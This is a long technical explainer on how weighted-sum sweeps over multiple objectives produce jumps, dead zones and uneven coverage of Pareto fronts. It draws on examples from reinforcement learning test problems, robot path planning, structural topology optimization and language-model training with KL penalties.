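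A fork in a robot's route is an extreme case. The policy already specifies what to do in both corridors, so changing only the action at the fork changes everything that follows. A language model's first token can work the same way, since each opening leads to different later states.

Luo and Pappas's application has both large and small jumps. A sensor with limited energy has to decide when to send its estimate to a receiver, and each corner of the front is a threshold rule. In a simplified version, suppose that every message arrives and that the sensor sends one whenever the last is n steps old. Raising n by one replaces "send" with "wait" in a single state, but going from 1 to 2 halves the number of messages, while going from 10 to 11 reduces it by 9%.

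### Points between corners

To reach a point on an edge, a policy has to randomize in the state where the two corners differ. The required probability depends on how often the policies visit that state. Suppose one policy spends 10% of its time there and the other 30%, and the aim is to land exactly halfway between their scores. The formula in Luo and Pappas gives

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.25

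so the new policy should take the first policy's action on a quarter of its visits. That action leads to longer absences from the state, which is why a quarter of the decisions accounts for half of the time.

No weight selects only this policy, because every policy on the edge is optimal at the same weight, as on the segment from B to C. According to Lu and colleagues, algorithms also miss such points because most learning algorithms favor deterministic policies, while almost all points on the front require randomness.

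Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, applies a similar analysis to language models and argues that the ties behind sudden jumps are common in reasoning tasks, where many valid chains of reasoning reach the same answer and earn the same reward. A small extra reward for brevity can then decide between them. Two equally correct answers of different lengths have Δx = 0 for correctness, so their switching weight is w* = 1. The system chooses the shorter answer as soon as brevity has any weight, and increasing that weight further doesn't change the choice.

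### A KL penalty

Developers of language models often subtract a *KL penalty* from the weighted sum. The penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

Consider a single prompt and treat each complete response as one action. If response i has weighted sum Sᵢ and reference probability qᵢ, the system chooses probabilities pᵢ that maximize

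Σ pᵢSᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where β is the strength of the penalty, in the same units as the scores. Adding a little probability to response i changes this total at a rate of Sᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − β. At the maximum the rate has to be the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would raise the total. It follows that

pᵢ = qᵢ exp(Sᵢ/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of its weighted sum divided by β. There is exactly one such set of probabilities for each w, and it changes continuously with w, so the jump is gone.

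In tasks with many steps, the same formula applies in each state, with the expected future reward in place of Sᵢ. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives this form for a weighted set of objectives.

Now let B and C be two possible responses to the same prompt, with equal reference probabilities. Their weighted sums differ by 14(w − 4/7), so the chance of C is

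P(C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−14(w − 4/7)/β))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% at the old switching weight.

| w | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 1% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 12% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 98% | 69% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 97% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 96% |

The chance of C rises from 10% to 90% over a range of weights (2 ln 9 / 14)β wide, or about 0.31β. At β = 0.1 this range is 0.03 wide, so a sweep in steps of 0.1 still shows what looks like a jump. At β = 1 the rise takes up nearly a third of the weight's full range.

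For any two neighboring corners, Δx + Δy, the size of the jump, replaces the 14. The range is 0.73β for A and B, whose jump has size 6. A KL penalty therefore smooths small jumps more than large ones, so a β that makes the switch from A to B feel gradual may leave the switch from B to C abrupt.

The reference model also matters. With unequal reference probabilities, B and C are equally likely at

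w = 4/7 + (β/14) ln(q_B/q_C)

If the reference model produces B nine times as often as C, the midpoint at β = 1 moves from 0.57 to 0.73. If it produces B a thousand times as often, the midpoint would be at 1.06, beyond the end of the dial. Even with all the weight on thoroughness, the system would choose C only 29% of the time. The user would see a long dead zone caused by the reference model rather than by the shape of the front. Changing the reference probabilities shifts the curve without changing its width.

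All this assumes a fixed reference model. Some training methods, including the one in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, use the current policy as the reference for each update. If the scores stay fixed, each update multiplies the probabilities by the same exponential. Ten updates with a penalty strength of 1 then give the same result as one update with a strength of 0.1. In this simple case, the smoothing fades and the jump returns as training continues.

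### How fast the scores move

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, measure how far the selected point moves along the front per unit of weight. For one prompt with a KL penalty, their formula for this *traversal speed* is

v(w) = √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(x − y) / β

Here Var(x − y) is the variance of the difference between a response's two scores, taken across the responses the policy would produce at weight w. The square root lies between 0.71 and 1, so the speed depends mostly on the variance and β.

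The variance is close to zero when the policy almost always gives the same response, and large when it splits its probability between responses that make very different trade-offs. The difference x − y is −4 for B and 10 for C, so the variance is 196·p(1 − p), where p is the chance of C. At β = 0.1 and w = 4/7, the speed is 350, so moving the dial by 0.01 moves the scores about 3.5 points along the 10-point distance from B to C. At w = 0.5 the speed is about 0.06, more than 5,000 times slower, so the dead zone has technically disappeared but the scores move too slowly there for a user to notice.

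Jiang and colleagues include the KL penalty in both objectives, so each axis of their front shows an average score minus the penalty. The square root comes from this choice. As w changes, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with x − y, divided by β. For the two penalized scores, the rates are (1 − w)·Var(x − y)/β and −w·Var(x − y)/β, and the square root combines them. On a plot of the raw average scores, B and C would have a speed of 140·p(1 − p)/β, which equals the speed on the penalized plot at w = 4/7.

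The analysis behind the formula assumes that, after a suitable change of variables, the objectives are smooth and strongly convex (curved everywhere by at least some minimum amount), and that the same constraints bind throughout the sweep. It also assumes that the weight always has some trade-off to act on. There is none if the two rewards differ by the same amount for every response. For tasks with many states, every state needs some minimum share of visits, and the formula becomes a matrix expression that requires the solved policy at each weight.

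Jiang and colleagues use the speed to choose unevenly spaced weights that give evenly spaced points. This is possible because the speed is never zero under these assumptions.

### A strictly concave term

Lu and colleagues smooth the sweep by adding α·f(π) to every objective's reward in each state, where f is a strongly concave function of the policy's action probabilities and α sets its strength. Strong concavity means that a mixture of two different sets of probabilities has a higher f than the average of their separate values, which makes the flat edges of the front bulge outward. They prove that for positive weights there is then exactly one best score vector, that it changes continuously with the weights, and that every point on the new front is best for some weights.

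Their choice for f is *entropy*, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely. Rewarding entropy has the same effect as a KL penalty whose reference model takes every action with equal probability, so the logistic curves apply here too. In the two-state problem, the action in state 0 changes gradually over a range of about 0.55α around w = 1/2, and the action in state 1 changes over a range of about 0.73α around w = 1/6.

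The smoothing lowers performance on the original objectives. At w = 1/3, the best corner scores (6.5, 8). With α = 1, the policy sometimes takes the worse action in both states and scores about (7.1, 6.9). A policy on the true front with the same first score could reach 7.4 on the second objective. With α = 0.1, the scores almost exactly match the corner's, but the changes between corners take up only 5% to 7% of the range of w.

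Lu and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained a simulated one-legged robot with α set to 0.02, 0.07, 0.2 and 0.8. Larger values made learning faster and more consistent between runs, but final performance dropped at 0.8. Xu similarly proves that, for reward changes in general, entropy makes the policy respond in proportion to small changes but also makes it more random.

In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) object that the entropy term gives biased coverage and can pull policies off the true front. They keep the rewards unchanged and replace the weighted sum with a smooth version of the Chebyshev rule, which is based on weighted shortfalls from an ideal value. For finite decision problems and positive weights, they prove that this rule selects exactly one score vector on the true front. If every weight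 stays above a fixed minimum, a small change in the weights moves the scores by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

The ordinary Chebyshev rule still had dead zones when it could choose only among the five policies. If the system can also mix policies, the rule's selection moves along the edges. With (10, 10) as the ideal value, it moves from A to B as w goes from 0 to 1/4, and from B to C over the rest of the dial. The rule selects B alone only at w = 1/4, whereas the weighted sum selects B over 24% of the dial. At w = 0.5 the rule selects a mixture of 71% B and 29% C, with average scores of (5.7, 5.7). Luo and Pappas prove that a rule of this general kind, in which improving any objective always counts as better, never needs to mix more deterministic policies than there are objectives.

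### Averaging over prompts

Developers usually test a language model on many prompts at each setting and average the scores, which can make a sweep look smooth even if the response to every prompt jumps. The following example is a deduction from the formula for switching weights, not an experimental result.

Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, each with a short answer that scores 4 for thoroughness and a long one that scores 8. The loss of brevity differs from prompt to prompt, from 1.7 points to 9.3. The switching weights then lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and suppose that they are evenly spaced. The average thoroughness is

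- 4 when w is below 0.3
- 4 + 10(w − 0.3) when w is between 0.3 and 0.7
- 8 when w is above 0.7

Between 0.3 and 0.7, each 0.01 increase in the dial setting switches about 25 prompts and raises the average by 0.1. Each individual jump moves the average by only 0.004, which nobody would notice.

This fits the picture of corners and neighbors. Each prompt is a starting state, and each policy on the front gives long answers to some set of prompts. A sweep passes through 1,001 corners, and neighboring corners differ in their answer to only one prompt. The corners are so close together that the front of average scores looks like a curve.

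More generally, the average follows the distribution of switching weights. If they all lay between 0.56 and 0.58, the average would cover its whole range over a 0.02 stretch of the dial, and testing more prompts would not make it smoother. This could happen if the scoring system's length penalty and the gain from a longer answer were each about the same on every prompt. The dead zones below 0.3 and above 0.7 remain in any case, because no prompt has a switching weight there.

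When a KL penalty and averaging over prompts act together, each prompt has its own logistic curve. If these curves are much narrower than the spread of switching weights across prompts, changing β has little effect on the average, though it still changes how predictable each prompt's answer is.

### Smooth averages without intermediate responses

At w = 0.5, the 1,000 prompts have an average thoroughness of 6, but no answer scores 6. Half of the answers score 4 and the other half score 8. At least three kinds of system could produce this average:

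- One gives short answers to half of the prompts and long answers to the rest, and repeats the same answer whenever a user asks again.
- One chooses at random between the short and the long answer for every prompt.
- One gives every prompt an answer of medium length that scores 6.

Only the last makes each response a compromise. The spread of the scores distinguishes it from the other two, which can be told apart by sampling several responses to the same prompt at the same weight.

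An even mixture of B and C has the same average scores as D, but the difference between the mixture and D matters to anyone who reads one answer at a time. If that reader judges each answer by its lower score, the mixture is worth 2 on average and D is worth 4.

If D is among the possible responses, a KL penalty does make it appear. D ties with B and C at w = 4/7, so the three are equally likely there if their reference probabilities are equal. However, D's probability never rises above a third, because either B or C has a higher weighted sum at every other weight.

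D becomes the usual response only if something other than the weighted sum favors it. Suppose the reference model produces D ten times as often as B or C. At β = 0.1, D is then the most likely of the three for weights between about 0.54 and 0.60, and at a weight of 4/7 it makes up 83% of the responses. If E had the tenfold advantage instead, it would be more than twice as likely as either B or C at 4/7, even though no weight selects it without the penalty. Both effects shrink as β falls. So whether a user can find a real compromise by adjusting the weight depends partly on how often the reference model already produces one.

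## Weight sweeps in simulated tasks, robot planning and engineering design

Deep Sea Treasure is a standard test problem for reinforcement learning with two objectives. A submarine starts at the surface of a grid and moves one cell at a time until it reaches a treasure. Deeper treasures are worth more but take longer to reach. The grid is small enough to calculate the exact weights at which the best treasure under a weighted sum changes.

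### Two versions of Deep Sea Treasure

Two sets of treasure values are in common use. Both versions have ten treasures, and the shortest routes to them take 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 13, 14, 17 and 19 steps. The treasures are worth 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124 in the original version, and from 0.7 to 23.7 in a later one. All ten are on the front in both versions. Below, w is the weight on treasure, 1 − w is the weight on time, each step scores −1, and later rewards count in full.

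The original values grow slowly at first and steeply at the end, so the front curves inward. Going for the deepest treasure instead of the nearest gains 123 points of treasure and costs 18 steps, so the two tie at

w* = 18 / (123 + 18) ≈ 0.128

Every other treasure has a lower weighted sum at that weight. The one worth 74, for example, has a sum 4.6 points lower. A weighted sum therefore selects only two of the ten treasures. In a sweep with steps of 0.1, the submarine takes the nearest treasure at weights 0 and 0.1 and the deepest at the other nine.

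The later values grow quickly at first and then level off, so the front bulges outward.

| Treasure | Steps | Where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 to 0.21 |
| 8.2 | 3 | 0.21 to 0.38 |
| 11.5 | 5 | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| 14.0 | 7 | 0.44 to 0.48 |
| 15.1 | 8 | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| 16.1 | 9 | 0.50 to 0.53 |
| 19.6 | 13 | 0.53 to 0.59 |
| 20.3 | 14 | 0.59 only, in a tie |
| 22.4 | 17 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
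| 23.7 | 19 | 0.61 to 1 |

Nine of the ten treasures now have their own dead zone. The exception, worth 20.3, lies on a straight segment between its neighbors, like D in the five-policy example. The dead zones still vary greatly in width. Those of the nearest and deepest treasures take up 60% of the dial, and six of the eight switches fall between 0.44 and 0.61. The eleven-step sweep selects the nearest treasure three times and the deepest four times, but never selects those worth 14.0, 19.6 or 20.3.

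So both versions produce gaps in a coarse sweep, but only the later version has weights that would fill nearly all of them.

### Respacing the weights

If the missing behaviors do have weights, a better choice of weights can find them. SURF, the method from Jiang and colleagues, estimates these weights from the sweep itself. It works in rounds:

1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train a policy at each one for a limited number of steps.
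2. Measure the straight-line distance between the scores of each pair of neighboring policies, and add up these distances from one end of the front to the other.
3. Divide by the total, so that each weight has a position between 0 and 1 along the front, and draw a smooth rising curve through these positions.
4. Average this curve with the estimate from the previous round, so that one bad measurement can't move the weights too far. In the experiments, the new curve usually counts for 30%.
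5. Read off the weights that correspond to evenly spaced positions, and continue training each policy at its new weight.

One round of choosing new weights can find more policies on the nearly flat front from the earlier example. The eleven-step sweep found only one policy between the two ends, so the only distances above zero are 6.7, between w = 0.4 and 0.5, and 7.4, between 0.5 and 0.6. If the new weights are interpolated linearly from these measurements, without averaging, all nine inner settings lie between 0.42 and 0.58. Five of them select policies between the two ends, with thoroughness scores of 1.6, 3.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 9.7.

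Jiang and colleagues also built a test in which the front stays the same and only the speed of the sweep along it varies. The error in the estimated positions grew roughly in proportion to a measure of the sweep's unevenness after one round, but the error hardly depended on unevenness after all the rounds.

### Results in four tasks

The main comparison gives SURF and evenly spaced weights the same amount of training. Its simplest measure is the *gap ratio*, which is the largest distance between neighboring points divided by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means even spacing. The table also includes results from merging the parameters of the two end policies. The number after ± is a standard deviation, and results without one come from deterministic experiments.

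| Task | Points | Even weights | SURF | Merged parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 16 | 17.16 | 1.45 | 1.04 |
| Fishwood | 11 | 1.75 | 1.12 | 1.90 |
| Mountain Car | 6 | 75 ± 97 | 3.75 ± 3.75 | 490 ± 401 |
| Reddit summaries | 6 | 5.89 ± 1.15 | 2.93 ± 5.35 | 161 ± 15 |

In Deep Sea Treasure, SURF ran for 30 rounds. Evenly spaced weights did badly. When Jiang and colleagues plotted the routes for six settings, many were nearly identical. They also measured *hypervolume*, the area of the score plot that the selected points dominate, and evenly spaced weights covered less than half as much as SURF.

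These results come from a version of the game with a KL penalty, where β = 1.5 and the reference policy moves in all four directions with equal probability. A submarine that follows a fixed route loses 1.5 × ln 4, or about 2.1 points, per step to this penalty, which is about twice the time penalty. The KL penalty replaces the jumps between treasures with fast but continuous changes, so the exact switching weights above do not apply here, and the ratio of 17.16 measures uneven movement along a smooth front.

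**Fishwood.** An agent divides its time between a river, where it may catch a fish, and a forest, where it may find wood. The experiment used 15 rounds and a KL penalty with β = 0.5. Evenly spaced weights were nearly adequate. Their gap ratio was 1.75, close to the 1.78 that eleven evenly spaced weights give on the quarter circle, and all the methods covered about the same area.

**Mountain Car.** A car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. One objective penalizes time and the other penalizes one of the three possible actions. A neural network learned the task in short bursts of 100 training steps, and Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment eight times. The gap ratio is very unstable here because two nearly identical policies make the smallest gap almost zero. For even weights, the standard deviation is larger than the average. For SURF, both are 3.75.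 Since no ratio can be below 1, a few SURF runs must have had much higher ratios than the rest.

The *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, depends less on the smallest gap. It fell from 0.73 ± 0.13 with even weights to 0.44 ± 0.20 with SURF. If the eight runs are independent, this difference is more than three times its standard error, which makes it better evidence than the drop from 75 to 3.75.

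Jiang and colleagues trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. One reward model scored each summary's quality, and another scored its faithfulness to the post. The KL penalty was β = 0.05. All models started from one that had trained for 10 epochs (passes through the training prompts) at w = 0.5. For the evenly spaced weights, training then continued for 12 more epochs at each weight. SURF started from the fifth of these epochs, used the other seven to adjust its four inner weights, and reused the two end models.

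The average gap ratio fell by half, and the coefficient of variation fell from 0.65 ± 0.12 to 0.30 ± 0.17. But the standard deviation of SURF's gap ratio is nearly twice its average. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the small evaluation batches of 64 prompts, where one unusually long or short gap can change the ratio a lot. The standard deviations cover ten such batches, drawn from the training data, but not differences between training runs.

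The merging results show why even spacing is not enough. In Deep Sea Treasure, merging produced the most evenly spaced policies, but they were off the front and covered about 20% less area than SURF's. In the Reddit test, merging had a gap ratio of 161. Merging does not optimize the weighted sum at the intermediate settings, so this ratio measures how the model responds to averaged parameters and is not evidence of a jump in the front.

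Even spacing can also conflict with other goals. *Optimistic linear support* searches for new corners where the weighted score could improve most. In Deep Sea Treasure, it covered twice as much area as even weights but had a worse gap ratio (26.85).

### Jumps that respacing cannot fill

SURF's guarantee assumes that the selected point moves at a nonzero, finite speed at every weight. Under this assumption, the error in the estimated positions shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor. Doubling the number of gaps cuts that floor to about a quarter. For Deep Sea Treasure, Jiang and colleagues checked the conditions numerically at 1,001 weights. With the KL penalty, some trade-off remained for the weight to adjust at each one.

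The five policies violate the assumption at every weight, because each weight is either in a dead zone, where the speed is zero, or at a switch, where the point jumps. The move from B to C is 69% of the total distance along the front, so a method designed to space points evenly would place six of its nine inner weights around 4/7 and the other three around 1/3. All six would select B or C, unless one fell exactly on the tie. Respacing the weights locates a jump more precisely, but no weight away from the tie selects a point inside the jump.

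Jiang and colleagues ran this kind of test on two smooth fronts that curve inward. With 16 evenly spaced weights, a weighted sum found only the two end points of each front, while the Chebyshev rule found 16 different points on each. Respacing the weights for the Chebyshev rule then reduced the gap ratios from 1.66 and 1.86 to 1.00. A user who needs the middle of such a front has to replace the weighted sum before changing the weights will help.

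They list as future work sweeps in which the speed falls to zero or different constraints take effect along the way. They also suggest that when a front is in separate pieces, distance could be measured within each piece, which would space the points evenly on either side of a gap without trying to fill it.

### More than two objectives

With three objectives, the front is a surface with no single end-to-end distance to measure, so Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen (2026) use area in *SURFACE*. They divide the set of possible weights into small cells and estimate how much of the front's area each cell covers. A cell that covers twice as much area as its neighbor should receive twice as many weights.

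Developers can also ask for more points in some parts of the front than in others. The density of weights is then

ρ(w) ∝ ϑ(f(w)) · J(w)

where f(w) is the score vector selected at w, ϑ is the density of points that the developer wants there, and J(w) is the area of front covered per unit of weight area. Setting ϑ to 1 everywhere gives even coverage. A developer who expects most users to want balanced answers could set it higher in the middle.

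Like SURF, the method alternates between training policies and moving the weights. Its guaranteed error floor shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/(M−1)), where N is the number of weights and M is the number of objectives. Doubling N therefore divides the floor by 4 with two objectives, by 2 with three and by about 1.6 with four. Jiang and colleagues report consistently strong results against nine other methods on standard test problems.

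The guarantee requires a smooth front on which different weights always select different points, so it does not apply to fronts with corners. The method can cover fronts that curve inward because it mainly uses a version of the Chebyshev rule, but it has no guarantee for a system with only a few distinct behaviors.

### Robot paths and regret

Botros and colleagues choose weights to keep regret low, rather than to space solutions evenly, which treats every part of the front as equally important. Low regret means that whatever weights a user has, one of the stored solutions is nearly as good as the best one for those weights. They tested this on a simulated vehicle driving from one position and orientation to another, with a planner that chose among paths with different turning radii. The objectives were path length and ride discomfort, which they measured from *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration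 changes.

With seven evenly spaced weights, several of the paths were almost the same, and the front had a large gap. The best weighted score changed quickly near one end of the weight range, where there were too few weights.

Their algorithm starts with a separate solution for each objective and then adds one weight at a time. At each step, it uses two bounds on the best weighted score to find where regret could be largest without solving the problem at every weight. In the five-policy example, where higher scores are better, the best score is never below the line of a policy already found. Because u(w) is convex, the best score between two solved weights is also never above the straight line joining the best scores at those weights. The algorithm next solves the problem at the weight where the two bounds are farthest apart.

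In the earlier search that began with A and C, the upper bound is 10 everywhere, so regret at w = 1/2 could be as large as 5. Solving at w = 1/2 finds B and shows that the regret there was only 1. The largest possible regret is then 0.86, at w = 4/7. Solving at that weight reduces the maximum to 0.67, at w = 1/3, and solving at w = 1/3 reduces it to zero. The bound on regret can be much too high at first, but it is never too low, so the algorithm can stop as soon as the bound is small enough. With more objectives, a linear program finds the weight with the largest bound.

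Botros and colleagues prove that this bound holds for every set of weights if the planner always finds the best solution. They then compared the algorithm with evenly spaced weights on many random destinations. With three objectives, three added solutions gave a median regret of 0.17 and a weighted cost for the vehicle about 8% above the best possible, while ten evenly spaced weights gave a regret of 0.23 and a cost 16% above the best. With two objectives, three chosen weights also beat ten evenly spaced ones, and ten chosen weights reduced the regret to zero. With four objectives, three chosen weights were about as good as ten evenly spaced ones.

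They also tested whether better stored paths help a robot learn what a user wants. In each of ten rounds, a simulated user compared two paths and picked the one with the lower weighted cost. The winner stayed for the next round, and the robot chose its challenger either at random or with a rule based on regret. Learning worked better with the paths stored by their algorithm, whichever way the robot chose challengers. With evenly sampled weights, learning often stalled because the set contained no path close to what the user wanted. Storing more paths did not fix this and slightly slowed learning for every method.

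The simulated users never made mistakes. Their true weights came from the same two sets being compared, which gave each method an advantage with users drawn from its own set. But evenly spaced weights failed for users from the other set, while the algorithm's paths worked well for both groups.

Low regret does not remove jumps. On the five policies, the algorithm stops after finding A, B and C, so a user who would prefer E still can't get it.

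### Load-bearing structures

In *topology optimization*, software determines where to place material in a structure, including how many holes it should have. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, designed a bracket fixed to a wall on one side and carrying a load on the other. They wanted to minimize both the amount of material and the *compliance*, which is the opposite of stiffness.

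De Weer and colleagues studied the jumps in a simpler problem, where they could find the exact best bar thicknesses for frames with two, four and eight bars. Every bar has a minimum thickness. As the volume of material falls, more bars reach that minimum, until the frame can't get any lighter. The best design then changes from eight bars to four, and later from four to two, and the stiffness drops abruptly both times. When the joints between the bars could also move, the drops disappeared, but the front still had a sharp bend at each change of frame. Without a minimum thickness, the eight-bar frame would remain the best and the front would be smooth, so the jumps come from this manufacturing limit, which rules out the designs in between.

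The bracket sweep used 100 evenly spaced weights at each of three minimum feature sizes. The resulting points were crowded in some places and far apart in others. At the largest feature size, a wide gap appeared where the bracket used about 73% of the available space and changed from one internal hole to three. The smallest feature size allowed many more layouts, including twelve that were each shared by more than one design and eleven that each appeared only once.

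De Weer and colleagues give two causes for the uneven points. The familiar one is that each weight selects a slope on the front, so evenly spaced weights produce points that crowd together where the front curves sharply. The other is that the software finds only a *local optimum*, a design that no small change can improve, although a very different design may be better. Each layout has its own local front. A slight change in the weights can send the software to a different layout and leave a gap in the sweep, even if the true best design has hardly changed. In one sweep, the bracket went from an eight-bar layout to a twelve-bar layout and back to eight as the volume increased.

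They then compared three kinds of method at 20 points each. A *constraint-based* method minimizes one objective while keeping the other below a limit, and moves that limit in even steps. They tried minimizing each objective in turn. The Pascoletti–Serafini method draws a straight line between the two ends of the front, picks evenly spaced points on it and searches outward from each one.

| Method | Hypervolume |
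|---|---|
| Pascoletti–Serafini | 0.4681 |
| Constraint, two variants | 0.4652 and 0.4644 |
| Weighted sum | 0.4629 |

The weighted sum spaced its points least evenly, and Pascoletti–Serafini spaced them almost evenly, but their hypervolumes differed by only about 1%. A sweep can therefore cover nearly all of the hypervolume and still give a designer very few choices in the middle.

In another problem, the bracket had to resist two different loads, and each method produced 30 points. The weighted sum's points clustered around a sharp bend in the front and left a gap where the front dents inward and the layout changes from eight bars to two. All the methods combined found only a few good designs in that gap. De Weer and colleagues leave open whether the front is continuous there.

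Starting each search from the previous design would make the sweep look smoother, but it can delay or hide a jump. De Weer and colleagues warn that such searches can get stuck on one local front even after another layout has become better.

### Geometry, optimization and noise

The Deep Sea Treasure calculation and the frames with fixed joints have exact solutions and no randomness, so any gap must come from the front and the rule that selects points on it. The SURF experiments on Deep Sea Treasure and Fishwood also have no random noise, but their KL penalties smooth the front. These experiments can measure how unevenly the selected point moves, but they can't show how often true jumps occur in unsmoothed tasks.

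If respaced weights fill a gap left by evenly spaced ones, the behaviors existed and the first sweep skipped them. If the gap remains, the front may be straight or dented there, or training may have failed to find the right policies. A constraint-based method can help tell these causes apart because it can reach points on straight and dented stretches of the front. Even then, a search may miss a good design by settling on another layout, as the bracket shows.

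Dominated points are a clearer sign of imperfect optimization, because exact optimization of a weighted sum with positive weights never selects one. In their sweep, De Weer and colleagues found dominated eight-bar brackets whose bars had come loose from the edges of the design area. They attributed these designs to the local search because other methods produced similar ones. They also ran a constraint-based method from 20 different starting designs for each of four bracket lengths. The results often differed, and some searches ended on a clearly worse front. Since the limits were the same each time, the starting design alone must have caused these differences.

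Noise makes a sweep look less even than it is. If five gaps were exactly equal, and each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of a quarter of the gap's length, the largest measured gap would typically be about 1.8 times the smallest. This is not far below SURF's average ratio of 2.93 in the Reddit test, so some of the remaining unevenness could be measurement error. The merged models' ratio of 161 is far too large for noise of that size to explain.

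Testing the same models on more prompts would reduce this error, but it can't show whether a model's unusual result comes from its weight or from chance in training. To find out, developers would have to train several models at the same weight and compare the variation in their results with the difference in results between that weight and the next.

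## Weight sweeps over language models

Researchers usually sweep the weights of a language model to compare training methods, so they plot average scores over many prompts. As the 1,000-prompt example showed, these averages can hide jumps that a user would notice in the answers to single questions.

Four studies from 2026 report sweeps of this kind, each with a different type of dial. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues) mixes the outputs that one model gives under different prompts, without any training. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues) trains with a rule that tolerates a loss on one objective when the others gain enough. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez) trains one model per setting from pairs of responses. Lee and colleagues train a single model, MAESTRO, which takes the weights from its prompt.

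| Study | Model | Objectives | Weights in the sweep | Prompts behind each average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Helpfulness and humor | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 | HH-RLHF test set |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Helpfulness with harmlessness or humor | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | Every fourth test prompt |
| Tsoi and Dönmez | LLaMA-2-7B and Alpaca-7B | Seven pairs, all including helpfulness | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, sometimes 0.9 | 400 |
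| Lee and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | Helpfulness with harmlessness or humor; summary quality with faithfulness | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | Test sets of about 2,000 to 8,500 |

Three of the studies use HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an assistant, and score helpfulness and humor with the same two small reward models, so their results are not independent. Lee and colleagues note that the humor model scores brief, casual replies higher than long explanations, so raising the humor weight also tends to shorten replies.

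### What the averages show

Luo and colleagues compared their method with three trained ones: a separate model for each setting, a single model fine-tuned with targets in its prompt, and a mixture of single-objective models. All three gave smooth, well-distributed fronts. Two methods that put all the preferences and weights into one prompt gave poorly distributed fronts.

If the six points are evenly spaced, each interval of 0.2 covers about a fifth of the distance along the front. A jump as large as the one from B to C in the five-policy example would have left an obvious gap, so the trained models show no large jump in the average on helpfulness and humor. They could still cover each fifth in a single step, because nothing between the settings was measured.

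The total distance also varies widely between methods. Tan and colleagues measure it as *maximum spread*, the root mean square of the ranges of the two scores. On BeaverTails, a set of mostly harmful prompts, their models reached 1.4, compared with 0.6 for the model with targets in its prompt. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on one pair of objectives and changed only its prompt to name another pair. The trained model covered four to five times the range of the base model without that training, which hardly responded to the weights.

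Some common summary measures can't detect jumps. One is *preference compliance*, the cosine of the angle between the weights and the scores, averaged over the sweep. Tan and colleagues report values above 0.9 as evidence of control. The five policies score 0.96 over the usual eleven settings, despite two jumps and three dead zones. Compliance is high because the scores of A and C point in roughly the same direction as the weights, even at settings where the user asked for a compromise.

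### When there is something to trade

A dial is useful only if the objectives rank responses differently. Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether developers can find this out before training. They took pairs of responses to the same prompt and measured the share that the two objectives ranked in opposite order, which they call the *conflict rate*.

The conflict rate is the share of response pairs for which changing the weight can change which response is preferred. These are the pairs in which each response is better on one objective, so the pair has a switching weight between 0 and 1. A response that is better on both objectives is preferred at every weight.

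Tsoi and Dönmez also generated one response per prompt from the starting model and measured the correlation between the responses' two scores. The table gives both measurements and the weights on helpfulness at which training improved both objectives.

| Second objective | Conflict rate | Correlation | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3% | 0.98 | At every weight |
| Coherence | 7% | 0.91 | At every weight |
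| Complexity | 20% | 0.10 | At two of five weights |
| More words | 23% | −0.16 | At 0.9 only |
| Fewer words | 77% | 0.16 | At no weight |
| Honesty | 18% | 0.85 | At no weight |
| Following instructions | 16% | 0.88 | At no weight |
| Truthfulness | 19% | 0.81 | At no weight |

The first five rows use HelpSteer, a human-scored data set, and their results mostly match expectations. With correctness as the second objective, a weight of only 0.1 on helpfulness raised helpfulness from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706, so a user who cares about these two qualities hardly needs to adjust the weights. Asking for fewer words produced a clear trade-off, with concise answers at low weights on helpfulness and more helpful ones at high weights.

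The last three rows use UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored. Their high correlations suggested that both objectives would improve together, but the second objective got worse at every weight. Much of the apparent conflict came from broken text. Some models wrote answers averaging about 970 words, and more than 95% of the responses repeated a four-word phrase. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers with a control on repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, more than the entire gain on the correctness pair. A text-generation flaw can therefore affect scores more than changing the weight does.

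The conflict rate measures how many switching weights there are, but not their values. HelpSteer's scores are whole numbers from 0 to 4, so many pairs in the raw labels must switch at the same few weights. For example, a one-point gain in helpfulness against a one-point loss of concision gives a switching weight of 1/2, and a two-point gain against a one-point loss gives 1/3. The training method reduces this clustering by replacing the second objective's labels with a reward model's fractional scores.

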